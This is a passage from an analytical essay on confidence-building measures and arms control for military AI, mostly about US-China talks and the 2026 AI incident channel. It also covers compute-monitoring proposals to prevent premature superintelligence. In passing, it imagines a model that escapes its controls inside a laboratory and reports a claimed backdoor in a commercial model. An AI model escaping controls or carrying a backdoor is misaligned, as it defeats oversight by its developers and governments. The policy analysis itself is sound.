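Some proposals from 2025 and 2026 treat these measures as a first step toward stricter ones. Marijan wants states to file voluntary annual reports on their military AI with an international registry, including accidents and near misses, and to invite foreign experts to demonstrations. Marijan expects that wider participation would pressure states that stay out, and that reassured governments might later accept formal agreements. The patchy record of the germ-weapons declarations is a discouraging precedent.

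Fujimoto and Benz think the time for AI arms control may not have come yet, partly because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They see confidence-building measures as the more immediate step, and they want AI researchers to help develop the tools that later agreements would need. This order makes sense because negotiators cannot design inspections around tools that don't exist yet.

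The most detailed plan has a different aim. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop the development of AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and offer the following sequence as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation:

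1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking AI chips.
2. They exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and notify each other before very large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify how each side uses its chips.
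4. A wider group of countries adopts the limits in a formal agreement.

Some disclosures in the second stage would be much more sensitive than others. The largest data centres are already visible in satellite images, so a list of their locations would reveal little and a rival could check it. A description of what the most powerful systems can do would reveal much more and be harder to confirm. Governments could therefore exchange the locations first and check them to find out whether the other side reports honestly.

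Scher and colleagues partly answer the objection that AI offers nothing physical to measure. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Under their final agreement, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. This would check training but not what an army does with a finished model. A drone can find targets with a small chip on board, and a headquarters might need only a few processors to run its planning software. Limits on training may therefore become verifiable long before limits on most military uses.

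One stage does not necessarily lead to the next. Each requires governments to reveal more, so they may stop when disclosure begins to harm their interests. In Europe, the move from voluntary notices to compulsory inspections took eleven years and required a change of Soviet leader. According to a New Books Network summary, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* finds that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. Governments that have already agreed on definitions and tested their inspection methods would be better prepared to use such an opportunity.

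## Winning agreement during great-power competition

Even a measure that reveals little and is easy to check works only if the rival accepts it and keeps using it. The United States and China have both had reasons to refuse. Some of these reasons are tactical, and a patient negotiator can wait them out, but others reflect differences in what the two countries stand to lose.

### Contact as leverage

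On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, arrived in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Three days later China cancelled talks between Chinese and American regional commanders and between the two defence ministries, as well as their annual maritime safety meeting. It also suspended talks on climate change and several other subjects. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, but China refused and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

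Military talks reopened after President Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023. US defence secretary Lloyd Austin spoke with his Chinese counterpart in April 2024 (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). That November, the Chinese minister refused to meet Austin. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes this as the first breakdown in a year. Beijing blamed its refusal on US policy towards Taiwan.

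Cutting off contact is an easy way for Beijing to punish Washington. It hurts nobody directly, Beijing can reverse it at any time, and Washington has usually seemed keener to talk. If Washington offers concessions to restart talks, it gives Beijing a reason to suspend them again. A minister loses little by refusing a meeting, so a better response is to choose measures that both sides would miss. For example, a navy that stops sending notices may stop receiving them too.

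### Whose safety the rules protect

In June 2023 a Chinese destroyer crossed about 150 yards in front of an American one in the Taiwan Strait. The next day, at a conference in Singapore, China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, said that foreign warships and aircraft should avoid such incidents by staying away from waters near China, and asked why the incidents always happened there. Chinese scholars have made a similar point in talks with American analysts, comparing crisis rules to a seat belt for a speeding driver. US Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin told the same conference that dialogue was "not a reward", and American officials argue that the rules protect sailors on both sides.

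Some arithmetic helps to test the Chinese objection. Suppose the two navies meet 200 times a year, with a one in 1,000 chance of a collision each time. Rules that cut this chance by 60 per cent would lower the expected number of collisions from 0.2 a year to 0.08. The Americans would have to operate two and a half times as often, producing 500 meetings a year, to bring the number back to 0.2. American voyages to assert navigation rights in the South China Sea did become more frequent after the two countries agreed rules in 2014, but the artificial islands China was building there at the time are a more likely cause than the rules.

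The calculation addresses only part of the objection, because Beijing dislikes the encounters with American ships themselves. If fear of an accident keeps some of those ships away, making encounters safer is a loss for China even when nobody is hurt.

American negotiators could reply by starting with cases in which China is at risk. The ship that American forces nearly boarded in 2026 was Chinese and was in the Middle East, where China has no coast to protect. China's navy also travels much further than it used to. In February 2025 it held a live-fire exercise in the Tasman Sea that forced airliners between Australia and New Zealand to change course. As Chinese ships spend more time near other countries' coasts, Beijing may come to value rules that protect visiting ships, as Moscow did in the 1970s.

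### Why openness costs the weaker side more

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military sites and let each other photograph them from the air. Khrushchev dismissed the idea as a spying scheme. The terms were equal, but anyone could already learn a good deal about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings, while Soviet secrecy hid that Moscow had fewer long-range bombers than many Americans feared.

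China makes a related argument about nuclear weapons, saying that the countries with the largest arsenals should reduce them first. Chinese experts also defend secrecy as protection for a small force. Suppose that two nuclear powers each need 50 surviving warheads to deter an attack, and that one has 1,000 warheads and the other 200. If an equal exchange of information let each destroy 80 per cent of the other's warheads in a first strike, the stronger power would still have 200, but the weaker would have 40, fewer than it needs for deterrence.

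The stronger side should therefore not insist on equal disclosure. It could reveal more or go first, and could ask about conduct instead of numbers and locations. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, points out that nuclear operators have long reviewed each other's safety practices without necessarily giving away sensitive information. She suggests that countries start the same way with military AI, through exercises on accidents or how to report them. This would let a weaker power take part without making its hidden missiles easier to find, though it would not relieve the fear that AI will find them.

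### Hoping to win

Each government hopes to be stronger relative to its rival in a few years. Neither wants to settle now because each expects better terms later, although at least one must be wrong. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described another obstacle in February 2026. He said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", because they want responsible limits but fear that they will limit themselves more than their adversaries will, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

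Two disputes make agreement harder. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Beijing sees the restrictions as an attempt to hold China back. On 8 September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale by training their own models on the outputs, according to The Next Web.

Confidence-building measures avoid much of this difficulty because they do not require anyone to slow down. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline in 1963 and signed their naval agreement in 1972 while both were adding nuclear missiles. Countries also have little to gain by delaying a measure such as accident reporting, since a future leader in AI would need the reports as much as a country that had fallen behind. Washington and Beijing agreed on an AI incident channel despite the copying accusations that same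 month. The accusations probably do make some measures unrealistic, especially shared tests of advanced models, because American officials will suspect that a Chinese tester is there to learn how the model works.

### Agreements that ended

A Chinese or American sceptic can also point to what happened to earlier agreements with Russia.

| Agreement | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 | Limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, with inspections | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended it too |
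| Treaty on Open Skies, 1992 | Let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| New START, 2010 | Limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, with inspections and data exchange | Russia suspended it in February 2023, and it expired in February 2026 |

Russia and NATO members blame each other for the breakdown of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Open Skies Treaty. Russia complained that NATO had expanded while its members refused to ratify an updated version of the conventional forces treaty. NATO members replied that Russia still had troops in Georgia and Moldova against those countries' wishes. The United States left Open Skies, citing Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia then left too, saying it feared that America's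 allies would share their photographs with the United States.

While these treaties lasted, governments destroyed tens of thousands of weapons under the first and made more than 1,500 flights under the second. But a Chinese official could reasonably ask how long the United States will keep to an agreement it signs, and Americans could ask the same about Russia.

Some smaller measures have lasted longer than the treaties. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) notes that Russia kept sharing information about its missile launches with the United States after invading Ukraine, even though it had refused to explain its troop movements under the Vienna Document less than two weeks before the invasion. Perhaps launch notices survived because they were so easy to provide and each side wanted the other's. If so, measures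 for AI should start with something that a government would still want to receive from a country it was close to fighting.

### New governments and critics at home

The United States voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) attribute this partly to the change of administration, along with greater international tension and objections to the wording. Xi has led China since 2012, but officials below him can lose their posts suddenly. Li Shangfu, for example, lost his post as defence minister in October 2023 after seven months.

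Critics can also easily attack contact with a rival as weakness. A 1999 US law forbids the Pentagon to arrange exchanges that would create a security risk by exposing Chinese officers to subjects such as nuclear operations and surveillance. It exempts search and rescue and humanitarian work. A negotiator who proposes joint tests of targeting software would therefore need legal advice before technical work could begin, whereas a drill on recovering a lost drone might fit the exemption.

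One way to help a measure last is to have it continue unless a government cancels it. Suppose a measure needs both governments to renew it every year, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that it lasts five years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If it continues by default and each government has a 3 per cent chance of cancelling it each year, the chance rises to 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent. These figures are invented, but a busy new minister is more likely to neglect a renewal than to cancel a measure that works.

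Hawkish leaders can also make agreement easier. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), a survey experiment on Americans by Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks, found that a president with a hawkish reputation could make a conciliatory move towards China with less political damage than a dovish one. Reagan benefited from this in the 1980s. Lower-ranking officials have no such reputation to protect them and may lose a promotion for being conciliatory.

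### Two powers or many

The American attempt to involve many countries began in February 2023, when the State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to check that their systems are lawful, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over actions critical to the use of nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries endorsed from November 2023 left this out. More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration, but China, Russia and India have not. China published its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023.

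The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, have also lost the support of the major powers. The table draws mainly on *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

| Summit | Text | Countries that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
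| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No |

Russia endorsed none of the three texts. The last count comes from the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The nuclear-armed countries on it are Britain, France and Pakistan. Ten countries joined after the summit, so some of the 50 that did not sign on the day were probably slow rather than opposed.

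RSIS attributes the fall in support to the summit's postponement, worse relations between Washington and Beijing, and a quarrel between the United States and Europe over Greenland. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised the organisers, told Reuters that some governments were also uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. But the text was hardly strict, since its request that countries share information about how they oversee military AI applied only "where consistent with national security", so each could decide what to withhold. It also omitted a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts, all of which the summits' own expert commission had recommended. The United States therefore probably refused more out of a general dislike of such texts than because of any one clause. China also did not sign, though its delegate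 promised openness and "practical cooperation", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

The United Nations has kept China more involved, but not the United States. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and one on military AI in general by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against both. China abstained on the first but did not oppose or abstain on the second. The second resolution led to three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026) calls this the first UN gathering on the subject and reports that the United States did not attend.

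The United States and China cannot wait for a text that suits every country before they agree on a measure to prevent a clash between their forces. They can agree faster alone, and they can exchange information that neither would give to 190 governments. A wider group is better for agreeing on common definitions and for dealing with incidents that involve other countries' drones. It also gives American and Chinese officials somewhere to meet when direct talks stop, provided both sides attend.

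### What smaller states want

In 2025 the UN's disarmament research institute helped run five regional consultations, held in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Many of the concerns recorded in Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* would not come up in a meeting between Washington and Beijing. Participants worried about armed groups getting military AI, about insecure suppliers, and that a crisis between nuclear-armed countries could escalate. Latin American and Caribbean states widened the discussion to policing, borders and organised crime. Participants in every region said that a lack of experts, data and equipment limited what their governments could do.

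This shortage also affects which countries are heard. When the UN secretary-general asked for views on military AI, only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 that had commented on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer countries have worked out a position on the wider subject. Many states said in the consultations that they prefer UN forums to separate initiatives such as REAIM. According to Just Security, governments still had to choose between the present scattered talks and a single UN process after the June exchanges. NDTV reported that India, which did not join the American declaration, used those exchanges to ask for fair access to AI for developing countries.

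Most countries will buy military AI instead of building it, and Argüello warns that this may make them dependent on foreign suppliers. A supplier may update the software remotely, keep access to the data and answer to its own government first. This dependence could also make confidence-building harder. If a small country's patrol drone crosses a border after an overnight update, its officers may be unable to tell the neighbour what went wrong, because only the supplier knows. A smaller state could use its purchase contract to require the supplier to provide the logs within a day, and it would not have to wait for either great power to sign an agreement.

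### Tied to other disputes or kept apart

When a measure offers one side little on its own, linking it to something that side wants can make a deal possible. The Soviet Union accepted the military clauses of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act partly because it wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders. China could similarly ask for easier access to chips in return for information about its military AI.

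In September 2026, Washington chose to keep export controls separate from AI incidents in its talks with Beijing. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the US trade representative, controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed notification of AI incidents. This stopped a dispute over chips from blocking an agreement about accidents. But it also removed the concession Beijing wanted most, so the United States could expect China to agree only to a measure it already found useful.

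An agreement that has to work in a crisis seems better kept separate from other disputes. China's suspension of military talks over Taiwan shows that a safety measure can be halted when it is tied to a political dispute that is certain to return. Negotiators who need a trade to get a signature can still make it a condition of signing only. For example, if China obtained a licence for certain chips in exchange for joining an incident-reporting system, the text could say that neither side may stop reporting accidents because of a later dispute over licences. A determined government could ignore this clause, but it would be breaking a specific promise.

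### Political statement or binding text

A political statement is quicker to agree than a treaty. In the United States, a treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate, while Shoker and colleagues note that non-binding measures do not need congressional approval. They add that a government can revoke such a measure to protest against a rival's behaviour. This makes signing easier, but it also explains why governments find it so convenient to use contact as leverage.

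The UN talks on autonomous weapons show how hard it is to agree on a binding text. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Delegates have argued over single words because a legal definition determines which weapons the rules cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal" in the description of the weapons, while most others feared that this would exempt systems that only injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets by themselves, but most others thought "identify" made the description too narrow.

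In September 2025, 42 parties said they were ready to begin negotiations on autonomous weapons. At the November 2026 review conference, Russia blocked the agenda and then rejected the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Delegates agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but its legal status is unsettled (Løvold, 2026; ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American as well as Russian opposition.

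A binding treaty has one practical advantage, which is that members usually have to give notice before they leave. The conventional forces treaty required 150 days' notice, Open Skies six months and New START three months. That gives other governments time to bargain or prepare. The protection is incomplete, since Russia suspended its participation in two of these treaties long before its membership ended. Still, negotiators could add a similar clause to a political agreement, with each side promising 90 days' notice before it stops sending reports. A political agreement with such a clause is probably enough for accident reports and advance notice. A limit on weapons deserves a treaty, because a country that gives up a weapon needs more assurance than one that only agrees to communicate.

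### Leaders first or technical staff first

American and Soviet naval staffs worked out the 1972 agreement away from political attention, and their knowledge of ships helped them write rules that captains could follow. In dealings between the United States and China, officers seem to need their leaders' approval before they can do much. Military talks resumed in 2023 only after the two presidents had met.

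The US-China working group on crisis communications met for the fourth time in November 2026, in Washington. According to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson said that the group had discussed how to carry out the consensus between the two presidents. The American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) describes practical steps, additional channels and faster ways to communicate, but does not mention the presidents. If an American offers a technical proposal without referring to what Xi has approved, a Chinese colonel may listen politely but have no authority to accept it.

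Leaders rarely settle details at summits, so each side can interpret their joint statements differently. The American and Chinese presidents can promise to report AI incidents without deciding whether a drone that drifts for ten minutes counts as one. With China, the most workable approach is for leaders to approve a short mandate first and for officers and engineers to then write the procedures. The mandate should name who may change those procedures, so that the two sides can cover a new kind of drone without another summit.

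Regular staff meetings also make the arrangement less dependent on how well leaders are getting along. Two weeks after the Washington meeting, officers from both countries met in Shanghai and reviewed how each side had applied the rules for air and sea encounters during the year. They also settled the agenda for a working group in 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026), so the next meeting will go ahead unless either government cancels it.

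## Judging whether a measure works, with the US-China AI talks as the case

Officials can meet on schedule every year without making anyone safer. To know whether a measure prevents accidents or wars, a government would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, and it can observe only what happened. But it can watch how officials and officers use the measure. The talks on AI that the United States and China have held since 2024 are a useful case because much of what the two governments promised is recent enough to check.

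### Why success is hard to prove

Rivals tend to agree on measures when relations are already improving. The AI agreement of September 2026 came out of a state visit. Chinese state television reported that the Americans fired a 21-gun salute for the visit, and the list of results included a welcome for two pandas to Atlanta. If the two countries have fewer dangerous encounters in 2027, friendlier relations may be the reason, rather than the agreement.

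Suppose two navies have 40 dangerous encounters in a tense year and 20 in a friendly one, and a new measure cuts both figures by a quarter. If they sign it at the end of a tense year and relations then improve, the count falls from 40 to 15, and officials can claim a drop of more than 60 per cent. Comparing friendly years with and without the measure (15 against 20) gives the true figure of 25 per cent. If they sign it at the end of a friendly year and relations then worsen, the count rises from 20 to 30, and a useful measure looks harmful.

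Another check is to look at encounters the measure does not cover. If ships keep a safer distance after an agreement about ships, and aircraft start to do the same without one, better relations are a more likely cause than the agreement.

When incidents are rare, their number can also fall by chance. If serious incidents happen independently and average two a year, about 41 per cent of years will have one or none even if nothing has changed. A total of five or fewer over five years would be stronger evidence of a change, since that would happen by chance only about 7 per cent of the time, but few ministers will wait that long to judge a measure.

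A reporting system is also hard to evaluate because it changes how many accidents are counted. Imagine that two countries have 20 AI accidents a year and tell each other about 2 of them. If they then cut the accidents to 10 and report 8, the number of reported accidents quadruples even though the actual number has halved.

Archives cannot prove that a confidence-building measure prevented a war. They may show that a general received a message and cancelled an alert, but not that the alert would otherwise have led to war. How people use a measure from day to day is therefore better evidence of whether it works.

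### Five tests

| Question | Evidence to collect | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Do people use the measure in quiet times? | Dated test messages and the time each took to get an acknowledgement | Staff may handle tests well but have no authority to send anything else |
| Does it survive a quarrel? | Messages and meetings that continue during a dispute about something else | It may survive because it asks nothing of anyone |
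| Do questions get answers? | The share of questions that receive a specific answer the other side can check | A prompt reply may be a standard denial |
| Do commanders change what they do? | New orders and training, and different behaviour that the rival can see | An order may exist only on paper |
| Does either side exploit it? | False reports, leaked messages, or silences timed to win a concession | An honest mistake can look like deceit |

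The most important test is whether commanders act differently, because a measure can pass the other four while the forces operate exactly as before. It is also the hardest test to judge from outside.

Governments should choose the pass marks before the measure starts. They might decide, for example, that duty officers must acknowledge 95% of test messages within ten minutes. Officials who choose the mark afterwards will be tempted to pick one that the measure has already met.

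### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and White House staff took part. They discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to Tsinghua CISS, the university centre that runs the Track 2 dialogue with Brookings. The two sides issued no joint statement and agreed on no project. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

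That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Tsinghua CISS describes this as a clear red line for military AI. Three days after the statement, Robertson reported that China's defence minister had declined to meet his American counterpart. The Geneva talks had no second round, and *China-US launch AI dialogue*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, describes a two-year freeze in direct contact between the governments on AI safety.

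The freeze began to end when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment.

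The two governments also agreed to build what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) calls a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but they meant different things by it. Liu compares the two accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concludes that Washington was promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. *Why US and China struggle to reach a consensus over future relationship* (Yang, 2026) reports that attendees at a Beijing forum in July were told the two sides still could not agree on what such stability would look like.

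On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. They were meeting for trade negotiations at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", and Chinese state radio called them the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. A day later, Stanciuc wrote that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

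Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. As the visit ended, Kelly and colleagues wrote that the leaders had finished "without a formal AI agreement". Within hours, the White House published a fact sheet announcing an AI dialogue and an incident channel, and Xinhua published the Chinese list of results. Kelly and colleagues' description is still defensible, because the two governments issued separate texts and neither is a detailed agreement.

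### How the two September texts differ

The passages on AI nearly match. Both include promises of a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in November and a channel for incidents. In Xinhua's Chinese list, AI is the seventh of eight points, between anti-drug cooperation and the pandas.

The American and Chinese texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The American text, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls it "super intelligence", or SI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use this term. But the Chinese list does not use it, and neither does the English version in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which refers to "AI-related incidents".

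The choice of word could decide which incidents the channel covers. The navigation software on a small drone is AI, but hardly anyone would call it super intelligence. If that software failed and the drone strayed towards a Chinese ship as a result, Beijing could expect a report under its own text, while an American official could believe in good faith that none was due.

The Chinese record of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, adds that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". "Misuse" might cover a criminal using a chatbot to plan an attack, which Washington would readily discuss, or an American commander using one to choose targets, which it probably would not.

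After the eight points, the Chinese list adds that the two militaries will sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. An English bulletin from Xinhua says they will sign it "as soon as possible", which sets no deadline. The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported before the visit that the two sides were discussing better communication channels.

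### What had happened by November

The two militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The United States sent Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon official responsible for China policy, and China sent Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy director in the office that handles the army's foreign relations, according to Newsroom America. People at this level can prepare a memorandum, but their superiors have to approve it. The American account does not mention a memorandum, and China's defence ministry did not mention one when a reporter asked about recent military contacts on 13 November. Its spokesperson did say the group had discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation.

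Two days later the Russian magazine Profile, citing sources in the South China Morning Post, reported that talks on the memorandum were moving slowly because of disagreements within the American administration. The negotiators were trying to finish before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. This account is second-hand and its sources are unnamed, but it is consistent with both governments' silence. It also suggests that Beijing is not always the reluctant side in military contacts.

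Bessent described the American plans for AI in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, and warned against "illusions" about their differences. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* notes that China's public summary did not list model testing or human judgement as subjects for the dialogue.

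On 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen was due to open, the governments had still not announced a date for the AI dialogue, according to EconoTimes. Udinmwen reported that Trump and Xi did agree that month to keep humans in charge of major military decisions involving AI. But there are no known reports that the dialogue met, that the militaries signed the memorandum or that the channel carries messages. Coverage of all three stops in mid-November, so any of them may have happened since.

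### Applying the tests

The United States and China have made little use of their AI talks in quiet times. The Geneva dialogue met once and then stopped for two years, and neither side is known to have sent a test message on the new channel. The two militaries have done better, since both of their working groups met in November, but yearly meetings give much less practice than the tests every two hours between the American and Russian centres.

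The measures have a mixed record of surviving quarrels. The nuclear statement of 2024 survived the defence minister's refusal a few days later, and China's 2026 wording on human control echoes it. But a statement that requires no further work is easy to keep, and the AI talks, which did require work, lapsed. In 2026 the renewed talks have outlasted smaller disputes, including the one over the copying of American models. In November, China's foreign ministry called spying accusations connected with the chipmaker Nvidia "groundless", and Bessent still planned to travel to Shenzhen. None of these disputes was as serious as the one over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

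Beijing accepted the American proposal within about five days, which is one encouraging sign that the two governments will answer each other's questions. But both wanted results for the summit, and a proposal is easier to answer than a question about a mistake. Beijing could try a harder question by asking Washington for an account of the near-boarding of the Chinese ship. The episode is over, so a factual reply would somewhat embarrass Washington but would not endanger any current operation. A refusal would show that the channel is unlikely to produce an answer when more is at stake.

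There is no public sign yet that commanders have changed what they do. For the AI channel, company engineers matter as much as commanders, because they will often be the first to notice that a model has done something it should not have. Good evidence that the channel works would be written instructions to American and Chinese AI companies on which official to call and how soon. Good evidence for the military memorandum would be a change that the other side's crews can see, such as answering the radio sooner.

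If the channel carries no messages, nobody can have exploited it much, though its design allows exploitation. Each government could ask leading questions to find out what the other's laboratories are working on, or withhold replies to punish the other for an arms sale. The channel has therefore not decisively failed any test, but the only one it has passed so far is that the proposal to create it received a prompt answer.

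### What the governments have not settled

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which events would be serious enough to use the channel, or what kind of notice each side would give. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side may misread a technical event as an attack.

If the two governments leave the choice to each other, they will probably report the wrong incidents. Let q be the chance that the rival notices an incident anyway, H the harm if it then misreads what it sees, and D the cost of admitting the incident. If a report would prevent the misreading, reporting pays when

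q × H > D

Suppose H is 100 and D is 10. A break-in that the rival has a 50 per cent chance of noticing is worth reporting, because half of H is 50, which is more than D. The rival might have only a 2 per cent chance of noticing that a model had escaped its controls inside a laboratory, so the government would keep quiet. Yet the rival might badly want to know about the escape, since its own models could do the same. If each side decides for itself what to report, the channel will mostly carry what the other side would have found out anyway. An agreed list of reportable events would help, although a government could still ignore the list if it expected nobody to find out.

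Staffing is also unsettled. The 2026 texts give the channel one sentence each, whereas the 1963 memorandum on the Cold War "red telephone", to which some people have compared the channel, specified terminals and circuits. Bessent's Treasury has led the American side and may be the right department to negotiate with He Lifeng, but it is not an obvious place for a duty officer who has to understand a warning about a drone at night. The State Department's risk reduction centre already has such officers, but it would need Chinese speakers and a matching office in Beijing.

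Having trade officials lead the talks also matters for military AI. According to Lonergan, the Americans first proposed notification of AI-related national security incidents, which would include military ones. The fact sheet refers only to SI incidents, and Bessent later referred to serious incidents involving each country's SI models. He Lifeng has no command over China's armed forces, which answer to the party's Central Military Commission under Xi. If the Treasury warned He's staff about a missing drone, they would have to pass the warning to officers who may never have heard of the channel.

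The memorandum between the militaries could fill this gap, but only if it covers uncrewed vehicles and AI errors. Otherwise, an accident with military AI might not be handled under either arrangement, because trade officials could treat it as a military matter and officers could treat it as an AI matter. The simplest remedy is for each government to name one office that receives both kinds of message and decides who needs them.

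Keeping trade officials involved has advantages. They meet often, and both sides want the tariff cuts they have negotiated on $30 billion of goods in each direction, so neither will walk out lightly. But linking the AI channel to trade also puts it at risk if the trade talks collapse.

Finally, the public texts do not state what a country must do when it receives a warning. A promise not to retaliate would go too far, because an attacker could send a false warning to gain time. Countries would more easily accept three smaller duties: acknowledging the message, passing it at once to the people who watch for attacks, and keeping it confidential for an agreed period. Confidentiality needs a time limit because the victims of an accident will eventually have a right to know about it.

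### The sceptical reading and the hopeful one

Sceptics can argue that the governments wanted something to announce at a summit, and that a channel without staff or rules was the easiest thing to agree on. They can point to the two years lost after Geneva, and to Trump, who agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An article from Tsinghua CISS adds that distrust is spreading into AI security. The United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and of power inverters that connect to networks. A Chinese government database reported what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned internal use of the model. The article warns that a cycle of such steps could undermine the dialogue.

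Chinese scholars have been more hopeful. Da Wei, who directs the Tsinghua centre, told Chinese state television that the AI dialogue and notification mechanism were especially important. Diao Daming of Renmin University said on state radio that the two countries could act as twin engines for the world's efforts to govern AI. Both spoke on state media just after a summit that Beijing wanted to present as a success, so their praise is weak evidence. aisafetychina also found Chinese experts cautiously optimistic in May, four months before the channel existed.

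A better argument for hope is that the leaders keep meeting. Shenzhen was to be their third meeting of 2026, and The Straits Times reported that they expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Each meeting gives officials a deadline to produce something. In October, experts at Brookings discussed how to run the talks, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan, a fellow there, has suggested starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow progress.

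The sceptics are more convincing about what exists today, since nobody can yet point to a duty officer or a test message, than when they treat this as proof of bad faith. The public accounts stop less than eight weeks after the September agreement. Washington and Moscow took more than two months to send a first test message after signing their hotline agreement, even though the technical details were already settled. If there were still no duty officer or test message by the spring of 2027, that would be much stronger evidence for the sceptics.

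### An American model in a Chinese power network

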